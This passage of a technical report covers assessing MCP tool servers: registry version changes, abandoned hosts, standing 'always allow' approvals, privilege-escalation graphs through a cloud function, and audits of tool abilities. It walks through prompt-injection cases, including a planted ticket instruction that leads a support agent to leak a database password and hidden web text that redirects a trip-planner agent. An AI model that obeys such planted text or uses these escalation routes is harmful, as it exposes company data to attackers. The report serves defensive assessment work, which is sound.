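| Server | Ticket tool server, self-managed, with its internal address | List of cloud machines |
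| Version | Build number and a digital fingerprint of the package | The machine |
| Owner | A named person in the support engineering team | The team |
| Tools | `read_ticket`, `post_reply`, `run_report`, with a saved copy of their definitions | A `tools/list` request |
| Credential | Temporary, from the machine's metadata service | Settings of the machine |
| Role | `support-tools` | Settings of the machine |
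| Account | Production account | Settings of the machine |
| Users | Support staff | Sign-in settings of the support application |
| Date checked | 1 December 2026 | |

The role `report-runner` is missing because the server doesn't hold a credential for it, even though one of the server's tools starts a function that runs under that role.

The record needs a date because the facts in its other fields can change without anyone updating it. An administrator may add a permission to the role, or a new team may start using the support application. AWS's sample configuration sets the proxy's version to `@latest`, so a developer who restarts an assistant may get different software from the day before. The operator of a third-party remote server can change its code at any time, without the customer installing or approving anything.

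### How published servers change after approval

Kraishan also measured how often such changes occur among public servers. In August 2026, Kraishan copied the whole official MCP registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, software packages and addresses of any remote endpoints in each version with those in the next.

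About half of the 8,900 servers (51.1%) had changed in at least one way. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning that the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. This figure is weak evidence of danger because it counts every rewritten description, even a spelling correction, and 36.4% of the servers had a rewritten description.

The more serious change was that the remote endpoints of 370 servers (4.2%) moved to a different host while their names in the registry stayed the same. An attacker who took over a server's registry entry could make the same change. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious and expects that most were routine, but neither the registry nor the protocol gives a client a way to tell whether a move is malicious. A company's assistant may start sending data to the new host if it looks up the name again, but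 if its configuration file contains the old address, it continues to call the old host, which the owner may have abandoned.

Among servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan goes too far in concluding from this that a typical review at installation is out of date the same day, because the time is counted from when the author first publishes the server, not from when a company installs it. Authors often correct mistakes just after publishing, and the figure does not show how often a server changes once it has been in use for months.

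Servers with silent changes were also more likely to trigger a high-severity warning from the code scanner. Among the 6,699 servers for which Kraishan had both kinds of data, the odds ratio was 2.96 (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the chance that a server has a warning divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this ratio doesn't quite mean that warnings were three times as common. If 7% of the unchanged servers had a warning, for example, the share among the changed ones would be about 18%.

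The correlation doesn't prove that changes make servers less safe, or that a changed version introduced the weakness. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both the changes and the weaknesses. Code size is another possible explanation, because Kraishan found in a separate analysis that servers with more code had more warnings, and larger projects may also change more often. Kraishan didn't adjust for size when comparing changed and unchanged servers. The hand check also showed that many warnings were false. It is therefore reasonable to use silent changes to decide which servers to review first, but not to conclude that a particular server is unsafe.

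A larger gap is that none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition. A server's author could add a tool that deletes files, or change what an existing tool does, without changing the registry entry. The inventory record therefore needs a saved copy of the definitions, so that the assessor can request the list again each month and compare the two. Kraishan similarly recommends that clients store addresses and package fingerprints at first use and warn the user if they change.

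These checks protect self-managed servers better than remote ones. A company that runs its own copy can pin the version and review each update before installing it. The operator of a remote server can change its code without changing its address or tool definitions, and no comparison from outside would detect the change. For remote servers, a company has to rely on the operator and on giving the server a role with few permissions.

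### Dead addresses and lasting approvals

Ox Security, which sells security products, studied 15,465 servers listed in three public registries. According to *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026), Ox extracted 5,095 different hostnames and found that nearly 16% led to addresses outside the United States, including in Russia and China. A server's location matters to a company whose rules require data to stay in one country, because MCP has no setting for region. A location outside the United States is not a weakness in itself, and a European company might prefer one.

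More than 100 of the hostnames (over 2%) no longer pointed to a server. Some were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and receive the calls from any assistant that still had the address in its configuration. This is the worst outcome of an abandoned host. The check is easy: the assessor tests every address in the company's configuration files and removes the dead ones.

Ox has a commercial interest in making MCP look ungoverned, and its figures count registry entries rather than deployments. A listed server may have no users, and a company's most powerful server may not be listed in any registry. The totals also depend on how and when someone counts. For example, Ox's figure for three registries, including the official one, is lower than Kraishan's for the official registry alone.

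Ox also tested whether an approval carries over to later requests. A malicious server asked Claude Code, running on the older Haiku 3.5 model, for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another prompt. According to Ox, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow". An inventory might also note which servers have standing approvals, because a later change to one of those servers may take effect without anyone being asked.

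### Accounts that the company does not know about

Most of the cloud searches above start from a list of the company's accounts, but an agent may be able to create accounts that are not on the list. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) relays a post of 24 November 2026 by Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS. According to Ganglani, a user asks Claude Code to set up AWS, the agent calls a sign-up tool on AWS's managed server, and AWS creates an account and returns temporary credentials to the agent.

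AWS's documentation confirms only part of this. The new kind of account exists, and AWS calls the unit that contains it a project. But as of September 2026, AWS's sign-up instructions describe a person in a browser who logs in with a Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon account, enters a code sent by email and chooses a password. They also state that the new sign-up is open to a limited number of customers. None of the nine tools in the July list for the managed server is for signing up. Both pages are older than Gaonkar's post and may not cover a newer feature, so the report may still be right. However, on 25 November AWS's *Getting started* still told users to sign up for an account themselves.

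A company's inventory can miss a new account whether a person or an agent opens it. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* explains that a user's new projects form a separate organisation, where AWS sets the organisation-wide policies. The company's deny rules don't apply there, its search for tagged roles doesn't cover the account, and its central log contains nothing from it. If an employee signs up with a personal Google login, the company's sign-in system has no record of it either. A connected coding assistant's credentials last 12 hours, and according to AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool*, the developer can renew them for 90 days before having to grant access again.

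To find such accounts, the assessor has to start from the developers' machines. The assessor runs `aws sts get-caller-identity` with each profile on a machine to get its account number, then checks that number against the company's list. Expense claims for cloud services may reveal other accounts. A new account is empty, so it poses little risk to the company's data until someone copies data or passwords into it. After that, the risk can grow quickly, because by default any program in a project can use everything else in the same project.

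## Tracing which data and systems a tool server can reach

The inventory record for the support server lists one role, `support-tools`. Its effective permissions cover the ticket store, a stored database password and the function `nightly-report`. These make up the server's direct reach, which is everything its effective permissions let it read, change or run. An attacker who takes over the server can also change the function to write to the production database, because the function runs under a stronger role, `report-runner`, which has write access to it. The production database is therefore part of the server's indirect reach, which is any further resource it can access through something in its direct reach.

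Indirect access is easy to overlook because each permission involved can look reasonable. Kohler (2026), in *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier*, describes an identity in a development account that can't administer production but can modify a function that has a more privileged role. That role can assume a deployment role in another account, and from there the identity can reach production. No single policy gives the development account access to production, so a reviewer who checks one policy at a time won't find the route.

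Attackers have used such routes. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) gives the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One as an example. The attacker used a cloud machine's role to take on a second role that could read stored files, and so obtained more than 100 million customer records.

### The map as a directed graph

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way connections called edges. For a tool server, the nodes are agents, tools, servers, roles, secrets, data stores and workloads (programs the cloud runs, such as `nightly-report`). Each edge represents an action that whoever controls the first node can take on the second.

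| Edge | Example | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| can call | Support agent → `run_report` | Whatever the tool's code does |
| acts as | Tool server → `support-tools` | The permissions of that identity |
| can read | `support-tools` → stored password | The contents |
| can change | `support-tools` → `nightly-report` | Control over what it does next time it runs |
| can run code under | `support-tools` → `report-runner` | The permissions of the second role, for code of one's own choice |

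The labels matter because what someone can reach depends on which ability they have. Someone who can read the function's code may learn how the report works, while someone who can change the code can use `report-runner`. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a single kind of edge for permission to "access or influence" something. That is enough to define when an agent's action breaks a security rule, which is the paper's purpose, but it is too coarse for tracing reach.

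The map should include some relationships even though nobody can move along them. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a free program that reads the settings of AWS accounts and turns them into a graph for BloodHound, the company's tool for finding attack paths. AWSHound has 156 kinds of edge, but BloodHound's path search follows only 36 of them. For example, a role's trust policy may name a certain user, but the user also needs permission to take on the role. AWSHound records the trust as one edge, which the path search does not follow. If the user also has the permission, AWSHound adds a second edge, `AWS_CanAssumeRole`, which the search does follow.

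AWSHound also ends paths at stored parameters and encryption keys, on the grounds that reading a secret gives an attacker data and not a new identity. This rule is too strict for the support server, whose stored secret is a database password.

### Steps that need two conditions

An attacker needs both the password and a connection to the database copy to access it. A simple path search can't handle this requirement, because it follows an edge as soon as it reaches the node where the edge begins.

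Logical attack graphs solve the problem by replacing edges with rules that can have several conditions. MulVAL, an open-source program that builds such graphs, takes a list of facts about a system and a list of rules, and works out what an attacker could achieve. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, explain its notation and extend it to AI agents. A rule for the database copy could look like this, where `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and":

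```
canUse(databaseCopy) :-
    knowsPassword(databaseCopy),
    canConnect(serverMachine, databaseCopy).
```

After the function is changed, it must also run before the new code has any effect. At the invented company, this second condition is easy to meet because `support-tools` is allowed to start the function itself.

AWSHound looks for combinations of permissions before the path search begins. For example, an identity that can create a role, attach an administrator policy to it and assume it can control the whole account, though each permission may be harmless alone. AWSHound checks for all three and draws a single edge from the identity to the account, so BloodHound can use an ordinary path search. With either method, the map contains only the combinations that someone has written down.

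### The traversal

With rules of this kind, an assessor can compute the reach by starting from what the agent or attacker has and applying the rules until they yield nothing new:

```
known = starting facts
repeat
    new = empty set
    for each rule
        if every condition of the rule is in known
           and its result is not in known
            add the result to new
            note which rule produced it
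    add everything in new to known
until new is empty
```

The procedure always stops, because the number of possible facts is finite and each pass except the last adds at least one. The order of the rules doesn't affect the result, since gaining one ability never takes away another. Recording which rule produced each fact lets the assessor print the route to any reachable resource afterwards.

Hu and Khurshid use the same idea for AWS permissions. If A(e) is the set of permissions that an identity or workload e holds, one pass replaces it with:

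```
A'(e) = A(e) ∪ (A(d) for every d whose permissions flow to e)
```

For example, permissions flow from a role to a user who has taken it on, or from a group to its members. Hu and Khurshid pass permissions along these flows until no identity's set of permissions changes. They then check whether an untrusted identity could use a permission it now holds to open a new flow, as an attacker does by changing a function. To find out which operations can open a flow, they reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and wrote 219 templates.

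An assessor can also work backwards from the production database, looking for rules that lead to it and then for rules that lead to those rules' conditions. This is quicker when a company has many tool servers but worries about only a few resources.

### The example, worked twice

The rules for the support server follow from its tools, its two roles and its place on the network, assuming that no firewall separates its machine from the database copy.

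```
controls server machine        → acts as support-tools
controls server machine        → can connect to database copy
acts as support-tools          → can read and write ticket store
acts as support-tools          → knows database password
acts as support-tools          → can change nightly-report
acts as support-tools          → can run nightly-report

can call read_ticket           → can read ticket store
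can call post_reply            → can send text to customers
can call run_report            → can run nightly-report

knows database password
  and can connect to database copy   → can use database copy
can change nightly-report
  and can run nightly-report         → can run code under report-runner
can run code under report-runner     → can write to production database
```

A misdirected agent can initially call three tools. The first pass adds the ability to read the ticket store, send text to customers and run the `nightly-report` function. The second pass adds nothing, because the agent can run the function but can't change it. The function may write to the production database as part of its normal work, so the agent can control when those writes happen, but not what they contain unless `run_report` passes on text that the function uses in its database commands.

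A server takeover starts with control of the machine and goes much further:

| Pass | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| 1 | The role `support-tools`; a connection to the database copy |
| 2 | Read and write access to the ticket store; the database password; the ability to change and run `nightly-report` |
| 3 | Use of the database copy; code under `report-runner` |
| 4 | Write access to the production database |
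| 5 | Nothing new |

If the company removes the permission to change `nightly-report`, support staff notice no difference because none of the agent's tools uses that permission. After a takeover, the attacker can still run the function but can no longer put code into it, and so can't use it to reach `report-runner`.

| Resource | Misdirected agent | Server takeover | Takeover without permission to change the function |
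|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket store | Read | Read and write | Read and write |
| Database copy | None | Whatever the password allows | Whatever the password allows |
| `nightly-report` | Run as written | Run and change | Run as written |
| Production database | Only the report's own writes | Any write that `report-runner` may make | Only the report's own writes |

AWS has separate permissions for changing a function's code and changing its configuration. The company has to remove both, because permission to change the configuration can also be enough to run code under the function's role, as Grzelak (2026) found in *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition*.

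The route to the database copy needs a different fix. The company can stop the role from reading the password or block the connection. Either is enough because the attacker needs both the password and the connection. If someone may already have copied the password, the company also has to change it.

### Agents that run on their maker's credentials

The traversal can also start from a person who uses the agent. In July 2026, SpecterOps extended the commercial version of BloodHound to Microsoft's agent products. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, explains that the maker of an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can have it sign in to other systems with the maker's own credentials. An employee who may use the agent but may not open certain files can then get at them this way:

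```
employee  --can invoke-->  agent  --acts as-->  maker  --can read-->  files
```

BloodHound calls the middle edge `AZAgent_ActsAs`. The file store checks only the maker's permissions, so the employee's own permissions make no difference. This path is an example of the confused deputy problem. Each setting may be correct by itself, since the employee needs the agent for work and the maker needs the files.

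An agent can also be open to anyone with the link, without any sign-in. If it runs on its maker's credentials, a stranger can reach data that normally requires an account. People with permission to edit the agent can change its instructions and tools while it keeps using the maker's credentials.

The "acts as" edge can overstate what an ordinary user gains. An employee who uses the agent gets only what its tools can do with the maker's permissions, but a search that continues through the maker counts everything the maker can access. That full reach is a better estimate for someone who can edit the agent and give it new tools. A more exact rule for the employee would count a file as readable through the agent only if the agent has a tool that reads it and the maker may open it.

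The invented company's agent has the same structure, with `support-tools` in place of the maker, so a trainee can use it to read tickets about legal disputes.

### Checking whether an edge is real

Every edge that depends on permissions raises the question of whether the policies really allow the step. One way to answer is to test sample requests, but there are far too many possible requests to try them all. AWS's Zelkova instead translates policies into logical formulas and has a solver reason about every request at once. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate this with a university course. A policy lets everyone read all the course files but denies students the exam answers:

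```
allowed = (action is "read" and file is in the course folder)
          and not (person is a student and file is the exam answers)
```

The policy lets anyone who is neither a student nor a teaching assistant read the whole folder, even though it appears to protect the answers. A user can find this gap by using Zelkova to check whether the policy allows anything that a stricter policy for students and teaching assistants would not. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. The method is sound, meaning that it doesn't miss a request that the policy as written would allow. It determines whether a single step is possible but doesn't analyze sequences of steps.

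AWS customers use this technique through IAM Access Analyzer. Its older findings cover access from outside the account or organisation. In June 2025, AWS announced findings about internal access (AWS, 2025). The customer selects important resources, and the analyzer evaluates all the relevant policies and lists the users and roles that can access each resource. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the analyzer can't do this for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

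If the invented company's production database were a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, the analyzer could list `report-runner` among the identities with access. An assessor would still have to discover that `support-tools` can run code under that role. The analyzer also wouldn't connect the stored password with the database copy, because a password login doesn't depend on the policies the analyzer examines.

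AWS internally uses a more complete system, Security Invariants, to check services before launch. It builds a graph of cloud resources and uses Zelkova to determine which access edges exist. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three roles. The first can take on the second, the second can take on the third, and the third can attach policies to the first. Whoever holds the first role can therefore make themselves an administrator.

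Xu and colleagues also found that the teams responsible for the services marked 7.0% of the system's findings as not useful. Most of these concerned weaknesses that another control already covered (5.2% of all findings) or resources used only for tests (1.7%). Only 0.1% of all findings were plainly wrong. These are good results, but they cover all of the system's checks, including those for missing encryption and logging, so they don't give an error rate for access edges. They also don't show how many real problems the system missed.

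### Following chains of identities

Unlike Access Analyzer, PMapper, a free tool from the security company NCC Group, shows which users and roles can act as others. It builds a graph with users and roles as nodes and this access as edges. According to DEF CON's *Principal Mapper (PMapper)*, a query about an identity first checks that identity and then every other identity it can act as. Steringer (2021), in *Tool Release*, adds that PMapper simulates AWS's authorization decisions locally and accounts for permissions boundaries, session policies, resource policies and service control policies.

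Researchers disagree about how much PMapper finds. Hu and Khurshid list five ways to gain permissions and report that PMapper misses three entirely, including running code under another identity. Steringer's feature list, however, includes checks for functions with overly powerful roles and for gaining a cloud machine's role by running commands on it. An assessor who relies on PMapper should first try it on a test account with a route like the one through `nightly-report`.

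*CloudLens* (2024) makes a different criticism, that PMapper has no nodes for data stores. The paper's own tool found 507 users open to at least one of six kinds of attack, and PMapper found significantly fewer. This comparison favours the new tool because PMapper looks for only one of the six kinds, gaining extra permissions. But the criticism is sound when assessing a tool server, because a path that ends at `report-runner` doesn't show which data is at risk.

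Cartography, an open-source project with far more kinds of node, collects assets and their relationships from more than 30 platforms, including AWS, GitHub and the sign-in service Okta, and stores them in a graph database. It can therefore help link a developer's company login to a cloud account. Other tools can search the graph, and Prowler's *Attack Paths Queries* describes how one security product does this. According to SpecterOps, though, Cartography records that a relationship exists but doesn't work out whether the permissions allow the action.

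AWSHound does work this out. SpecterOps gives the example of a role whose own policy lets it create functions and assign any role to them, which would normally make it as powerful as the strongest role available. But the role's permission boundary omits the right to assign roles, so AWSHound draws no edge. In one run on more than 500 accounts, AWSHound produced about 160,000 nodes and 10.5 million edges in around 15 minutes. SpecterOps gives no error rate for AWSHound.

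AWSHound would find the most serious route from the support server, since it has edges for changing a function's code and for the role a function runs as. The path would stop at `report-runner`, because none of AWSHound's nine collectors covers AWS's database services. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) lists RDS, one of those services, among planned additions to the commercial version.

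### Mapping the agent's side

Tools that map cloud permissions generally start with a role or a machine. Several research projects map the rest of the path, from the text an agent reads to the operation it carries out.

ATAG adds facts about agents to MulVAL, such as which agent receives the user's input, which agents exchange messages, and which known weaknesses the underlying model has. One of its rules marks an agent as vulnerable to prompt injection if the agent takes user input, its model has a certain weakness, and nothing cleans the input. Gandhi and colleagues tried ATAG on a trip planner with three agents. A line planted in the request sends the research agent to a malicious website, whose hidden text leads the last agent to recommend a place the attacker chose. ATAG's graph included each step and its conditions. In this case study and a second one on an email assistant, the team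 used attacks it had worked out itself. The results show that the rules can describe known attacks, but not how often they would reveal unknown ones.

AgentLens builds its graph from the agent's source code, using calls between components and flows of data and control as edges. It searches the graph for paths from text that an outsider can influence to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and then attacks the agent along each path to see whether the path works. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, applied it to five popular coding agents, where 70 paths led to 44 confirmed flaws (63%). In a test on 20 known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it found 15 and raised no false alarms. The language model behind AgentLens found at most two without the graph and the testing procedure.

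*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent-BOM, a graph that records what an agent did. One layer of the graph contains fixed parts, such as tools and stored memory, and the other contains events during a run, such as goals, decisions and actions. An investigator starts at a suspicious event, traces its causes backwards and its effects forwards, and checks whether the agent had authorization for what it did. The researchers reconstructed four staged attacks in OpenClaw. The method is more useful after an incident than before one, because a route that no agent has taken leaves no events to trace.

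| Method | Input | Edges | Output | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | Policies and a question about them | None | A proof, or a request that breaks the rule | No error rate; sound by design |
| IAM Access Analyzer | An organisation's policies and chosen resources | Identity can access resource | List of identities with access | None reported |
| PMapper | Policies of users, roles and some resources | One identity can become another | Answers to queries, diagrams | Coverage in dispute |
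| Cartography | Data from more than 30 platforms | Recorded relationships | Searchable graph | None reported |
| AWSHound | Settings of AWS accounts | Permitted actions and recorded relationships | Attack paths | None reported |
| BloodHound for Microsoft agents | Settings of agents, automated workflows and identities | Can invoke, acts as, owns, uses | Attack paths | None reported |
| MulVAL with ATAG | Description of the agents and known model weaknesses | Rules with several conditions | Scored attack paths | Two case studies |
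| Agent-BOM | An agent's parts and records of its runs | Dependencies, causes and effects | Reconstructed chain of events | Four staged attacks |
| AgentLens | Source code and configuration | Calls, data flow, control flow | Paths tested by attack | 44 flaws from 70 paths; 15 of 20 known flaws |

No method in the table covers the whole route from a customer's ticket to the production database. An assessor can join two maps at the tool server, one showing the agent and its tools and the other showing the role and the systems and data it can reach.

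### Missing and false edges

A false edge in the map makes the company repair something harmless, while a missing edge can lead it to believe wrongly that a server is safe. These tools differ in how they treat doubtful cases.

A policy may allow an action only from certain networks or only with a second sign-in step, and AWSHound can't determine whether an attacker would meet such a condition. It generally keeps permissions it can't rule out, ignores denials it can't confirm, and attaches the conditions to the graph edge for a person to check. As an exception, it draws no edge for an encryption key whose policy it couldn't collect.

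BloodHound's extension for Microsoft agents leaves out doubtful relationships. It draws an "acts as" edge only after confirming that the agent doesn't use the credentials of the person who invokes it. It currently omits several other relationships, including the sharing of connections between users, because SpecterOps can't yet collect them reliably. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its edges have a defensible meaning. Leaving out doubtful relationships is a good policy for deciding what to repair, since a security team soon stops trusting a tool that reports paths that don't exist. It is less suitable for deciding that a server is safe, because a path may be missing from the graph only because the data is incomplete.

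An assessor can combine both approaches by marking each edge as confirmed or doubtful and running the traversal twice, once with only the confirmed edges and once with all of them. If the assessor has listed every possible edge, the true reach lies between the two results. Suppose nobody at the invented company knows whether a firewall blocks the connection to the database copy. A takeover then certainly reaches the ticket store and the production database, and may reach the copy. The difference between the two results also shows which facts are worth checking first.

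Edges that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. AWSHound doesn't collect secret values, function code or network rules. Leaving out secret values is sensible, since a file of a company's passwords would be valuable to an attacker, but the assessor then has to ask each secret's owner which system the secret opens and check the network route separately. AWSHound also skips any account it can't enter, noting this in its log, and doesn't collect storage buckets unless the user asks for them.

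Access maps also go out of date. IAM Access Analyzer can take up to 30 minutes to update its findings about outside access after a policy changes, and up to 24 hours after a resource control policy changes.

### Why the number of reachable nodes is a poor measure

A score based on the number of nodes a server can reach depends heavily on what the map's designer chose to count as a node. For example, AWSHound can record up to 1,000 files in each storage bucket as separate nodes, so access to a single bucket of test images could add 1,001 nodes, while access to a production database might add one.

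Counting attack paths is no better, because many paths share the same steps. Dolphin LLC's *AgentHound*, a free tool that maps the MCP servers in a coding assistant's settings, shows a sample result with 38 nodes, 41 edges and 72 attack paths. Removing one shared step could eliminate dozens of those paths. Counting weak points can also mislead. Lv and colleagues found that the coding agent Goose had more possibly weak components than Aider, another coding agent (303 versus 60), but fewer attack paths (12 versus 19).

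ATAG calculates an agent's risk score by multiplying its number of interactions by the success rate of known attacks on its model. The number of interactions is a stand-in for the harm an attacker could do with the agent, and Gandhi and colleagues describe it as a heuristic. It would give an agent that exchanges harmless messages with ten others a higher impact than an agent whose only connection leads to a production database.

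The support server shows the same problem on a small scale. Either removing the permission to change `nightly-report` or blocking the connection to the database copy reduces the number of data stores an attacker can reach from three to two. By that count the two repairs are equal, although the first protects the live production system and the second only a copy. A more useful result lists each data store with the kind of access, the route, and any doubtful steps, so that the assessor can weigh each one by what the company would lose.

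## What the tools can do, alone and together

A misdirected agent at the invented company can only act through `read_ticket`, `post_reply` and `run_report`. The harm it can do depends on what each tool does and which other tools are available in the same session. An assessor can start by identifying which of six abilities each tool has. One tool may have several.

| Ability | Typical tool | Possible harm | Support server |
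|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch a record or file | Private data or a password enters the model's input | `read_ticket` |
| Write | Update a record | False or damaged records | `run_report`, through the report's own writes |
| Delete | Remove a table or a machine | Lost data, stopped services | None |
| Run code | Start a function, run a command | Whatever the code's identity may do | `run_report`, one fixed program |
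| Send data out | Send an email, post a message | Private data reaches an outsider | `post_reply` |
| Change permissions | Attach a policy to a role | Wider access for later calls | None |

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, sorts 177,436 public MCP tools into three broader groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Action tools' share of total use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimates use from software downloads, so the figures don't show how often agents called the tools. "Action" is also too broad a category for a risk assessment, since it covers both editing a document and transferring money.

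PolicyLayer's *The State of MCP Security* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. Of 32,820 public servers, 91.4% had a tool that reads, 57.9% one that writes, 28.1% one that destroys data and 26.2% one that executes commands or code. PolicyLayer sells a gateway for controlling tool calls. The percentages are rough because the company's classifier relies mainly on the verb in a tool's name, and only 0.3% of the results have been verified by the company. For example, the classifier counts `high_refund_ratio`, on a server for the payment company Stripe, among the tools that move money, although the name suggests a statistic.

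### Narrow and general tools

`read_ticket` takes a ticket number and returns one ticket. Suppose the ticket store were an SQL database, and a developer replaced `read_ticket` with a tool called `query_database` that accepts any SQL statement. The agent could then send any of these:

```
SELECT text FROM tickets WHERE id = 4127;
UPDATE tickets SET status = 'closed';
DELETE FROM tickets;
GRANT ALL ON tickets TO another_user;
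```

The first statement reads one ticket, the second closes every ticket, the third deletes them all, and the fourth gives another user full access. The database login's permissions determine which statements succeed, so a read-only login is a good safeguard. A check that each statement starts with `SELECT` is weaker, because in many databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data.

Few tools run commands. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 5.0% of the tools it examined execute terminal commands and 7.1% access databases. But a score based on the number of tools can understate their risk. PolicyLayer multiplies a server's number of tools by their average risk weight, which is the same as adding up the weights. No weight exceeds 1, so a server whose only tool can run any command scores at most 1. The highest-ranked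 server, which has 680 firewall management tools, scores 227.2.

### How a read-only tool can leak data

A read-only tool can expose a secret by returning it. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) used several such tools in attacks. One, `printEnv`, returns a program's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Another, `read_file`, can return an assistant's `mcp.json` file and any keys in it.

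Once a secret is in the model's input, any tool that sends text can pass it on. If the invented company added a tool that reads stored secrets, a planted instruction could make the agent fetch the database password and send it to a customer with `post_reply`, even though "read-only" would be an accurate label for the new tool.

Some read-only tools can also send data out without being combined with other tools. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing on the sites it visits, but whoever runs a site can see the address the tool requests. If an agent puts a password in that address, the site's operator can read it.

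### Establishing what a tool does

An assessor has four kinds of evidence about a tool: its labels, its description, its code and its behaviour when someone runs it.

MCP has four optional labels for a tool's behaviour, and cautious defaults apply when a label is missing (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Label | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
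| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with people or systems outside a closed domain? | Yes |

The server's author writes the labels, and nothing in the protocol checks them. The specification therefore tells clients not to trust labels from untrusted servers. A client may skip the approval prompt for a read-only tool on a trusted server, but doing this for an unknown server would let its author switch off the prompt.

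Even an honest label can mislead. The author of `read_ticket` might set `openWorldHint` to false because the tool reads only the company's own ticket store. But strangers wrote the text in that store, so the tool's output can contain planted instructions.

Descriptions contain more detail than labels, but they often leave out the dangers. PolicyLayer searched 517,973 tool descriptions for warnings such as "irreversible" or "deletes" and found them in 3.6%. Many of the other descriptions need no warning because the tools are harmless.

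Descriptions can also suggest abilities that a tool doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues had a language model read the descriptions of 12,230 tools, and three people checked its answers. They marked 5,666 tools as possibly useful to a data thief, but could confirm only 1,062 of these when they ran them. Some of the others may work too, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

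Code is better evidence of what a tool can do, but Kraishan's hand check showed that automated scanners often misread it. The operator of a remote server may not publish the code. Running the tool in a test account with invented data shows which operations it requests from the cloud, but only for the arguments that someone tried.

A cautious assessor counts an ability as present if any of this evidence points to it, and as absent only if the code or the role's permissions rule it out.

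### An automated audit

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes mcp-sec-audit, a free program that first searches a server's Python code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest what the tools can do. For example, `subprocess.run` suggests that a tool can run commands. In an optional second stage, the program starts the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile arguments and records the resulting commands, file operations and network connections.

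The program multiplies its confidence in each ability by a weight for that ability and adds up the results:

```
score = sum over abilities of (weight × confidence)
```

It then converts the score to a risk level from low to critical. Huang and colleagues tested it on three sets of tools and servers:

| Test set | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious tool that the researchers wrote | Search | Found command execution, file access and network access; score 42.5 out of 100, medium risk |
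| 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions | Search | Detected 367 (74.7%) |
| Nine deliberately vulnerable servers | Search | Detected both Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript ones |
| The same nine servers | Container | Detected all nine |

The paper also reports a 100% detection rate on MCPTox, but only for samples with explicit signs of an ability. The program searches for such signs, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks that lack them. The perfect result in the container is also hard to interpret, because the set included no harmless servers and a program that flagged every server would have scored the same.

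The scores have further problems. Five of the nine vulnerable servers scored exactly 60.7 in the container, although their flaws ranged from hidden instructions to outdated packages. The score probably reflects something these servers have in common when they run, not their individual flaws. The paper's text also gives the average increase from the first stage to the second as 36.2 points, but the average calculated from its table is 52.2.

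The categories are a bigger limitation for a server with cloud credentials. None of the nine reported for MCPTox covers cloud operations or permission changes. The program would probably report all three of the support server's tools as outgoing network connections, and would do the same for a tool that deletes a production database through the cloud provider. It also has no information about the server's task or cloud role, so it can't determine whether a permission is excessive. The program is useful for a first look at an unfamiliar Python server, but its score shouldn't go into a risk estimate.

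### Google Cloud's rule against tools that write

Google Cloud can enforce a read-only label instead of merely displaying it. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that a call to one of its managed tool servers needs two permissions, one for calling MCP tools and one for the underlying operation. An administrator can deny the first permission for every tool without a read-only label. In shortened form, the rule is:

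```
Deny mcp.tools.call if
    tool.isReadOnly (false when missing) is false
```

The rule blocks tools that are labelled as able to write and tools that have no label. It also covers tools that Google adds later, which is useful because an agent may start using a new tool without anyone at the company reviewing it. According to Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use*, administrators can apply such a rule to a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation.

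The label belongs to a tool on Google's server, so the customer relies on Google to set it correctly. This is more reasonable than relying on the author of an unknown server, because the customer already trusts Google to run the service and check its permissions.

The rule covers only Google Cloud's own servers, except the one for Resource Manager, the service that organises a customer's projects. Google Cloud checks the label only when a request needs the permission to call MCP tools. As with AWS's labels, the rule therefore doesn't apply to ordinary requests from a self-managed server or a shell. The administrator has to limit the underlying permissions as well.

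The rule also leaves every read-only tool available, so it protects data from changes but not from leaks.

### Three conditions for a leak

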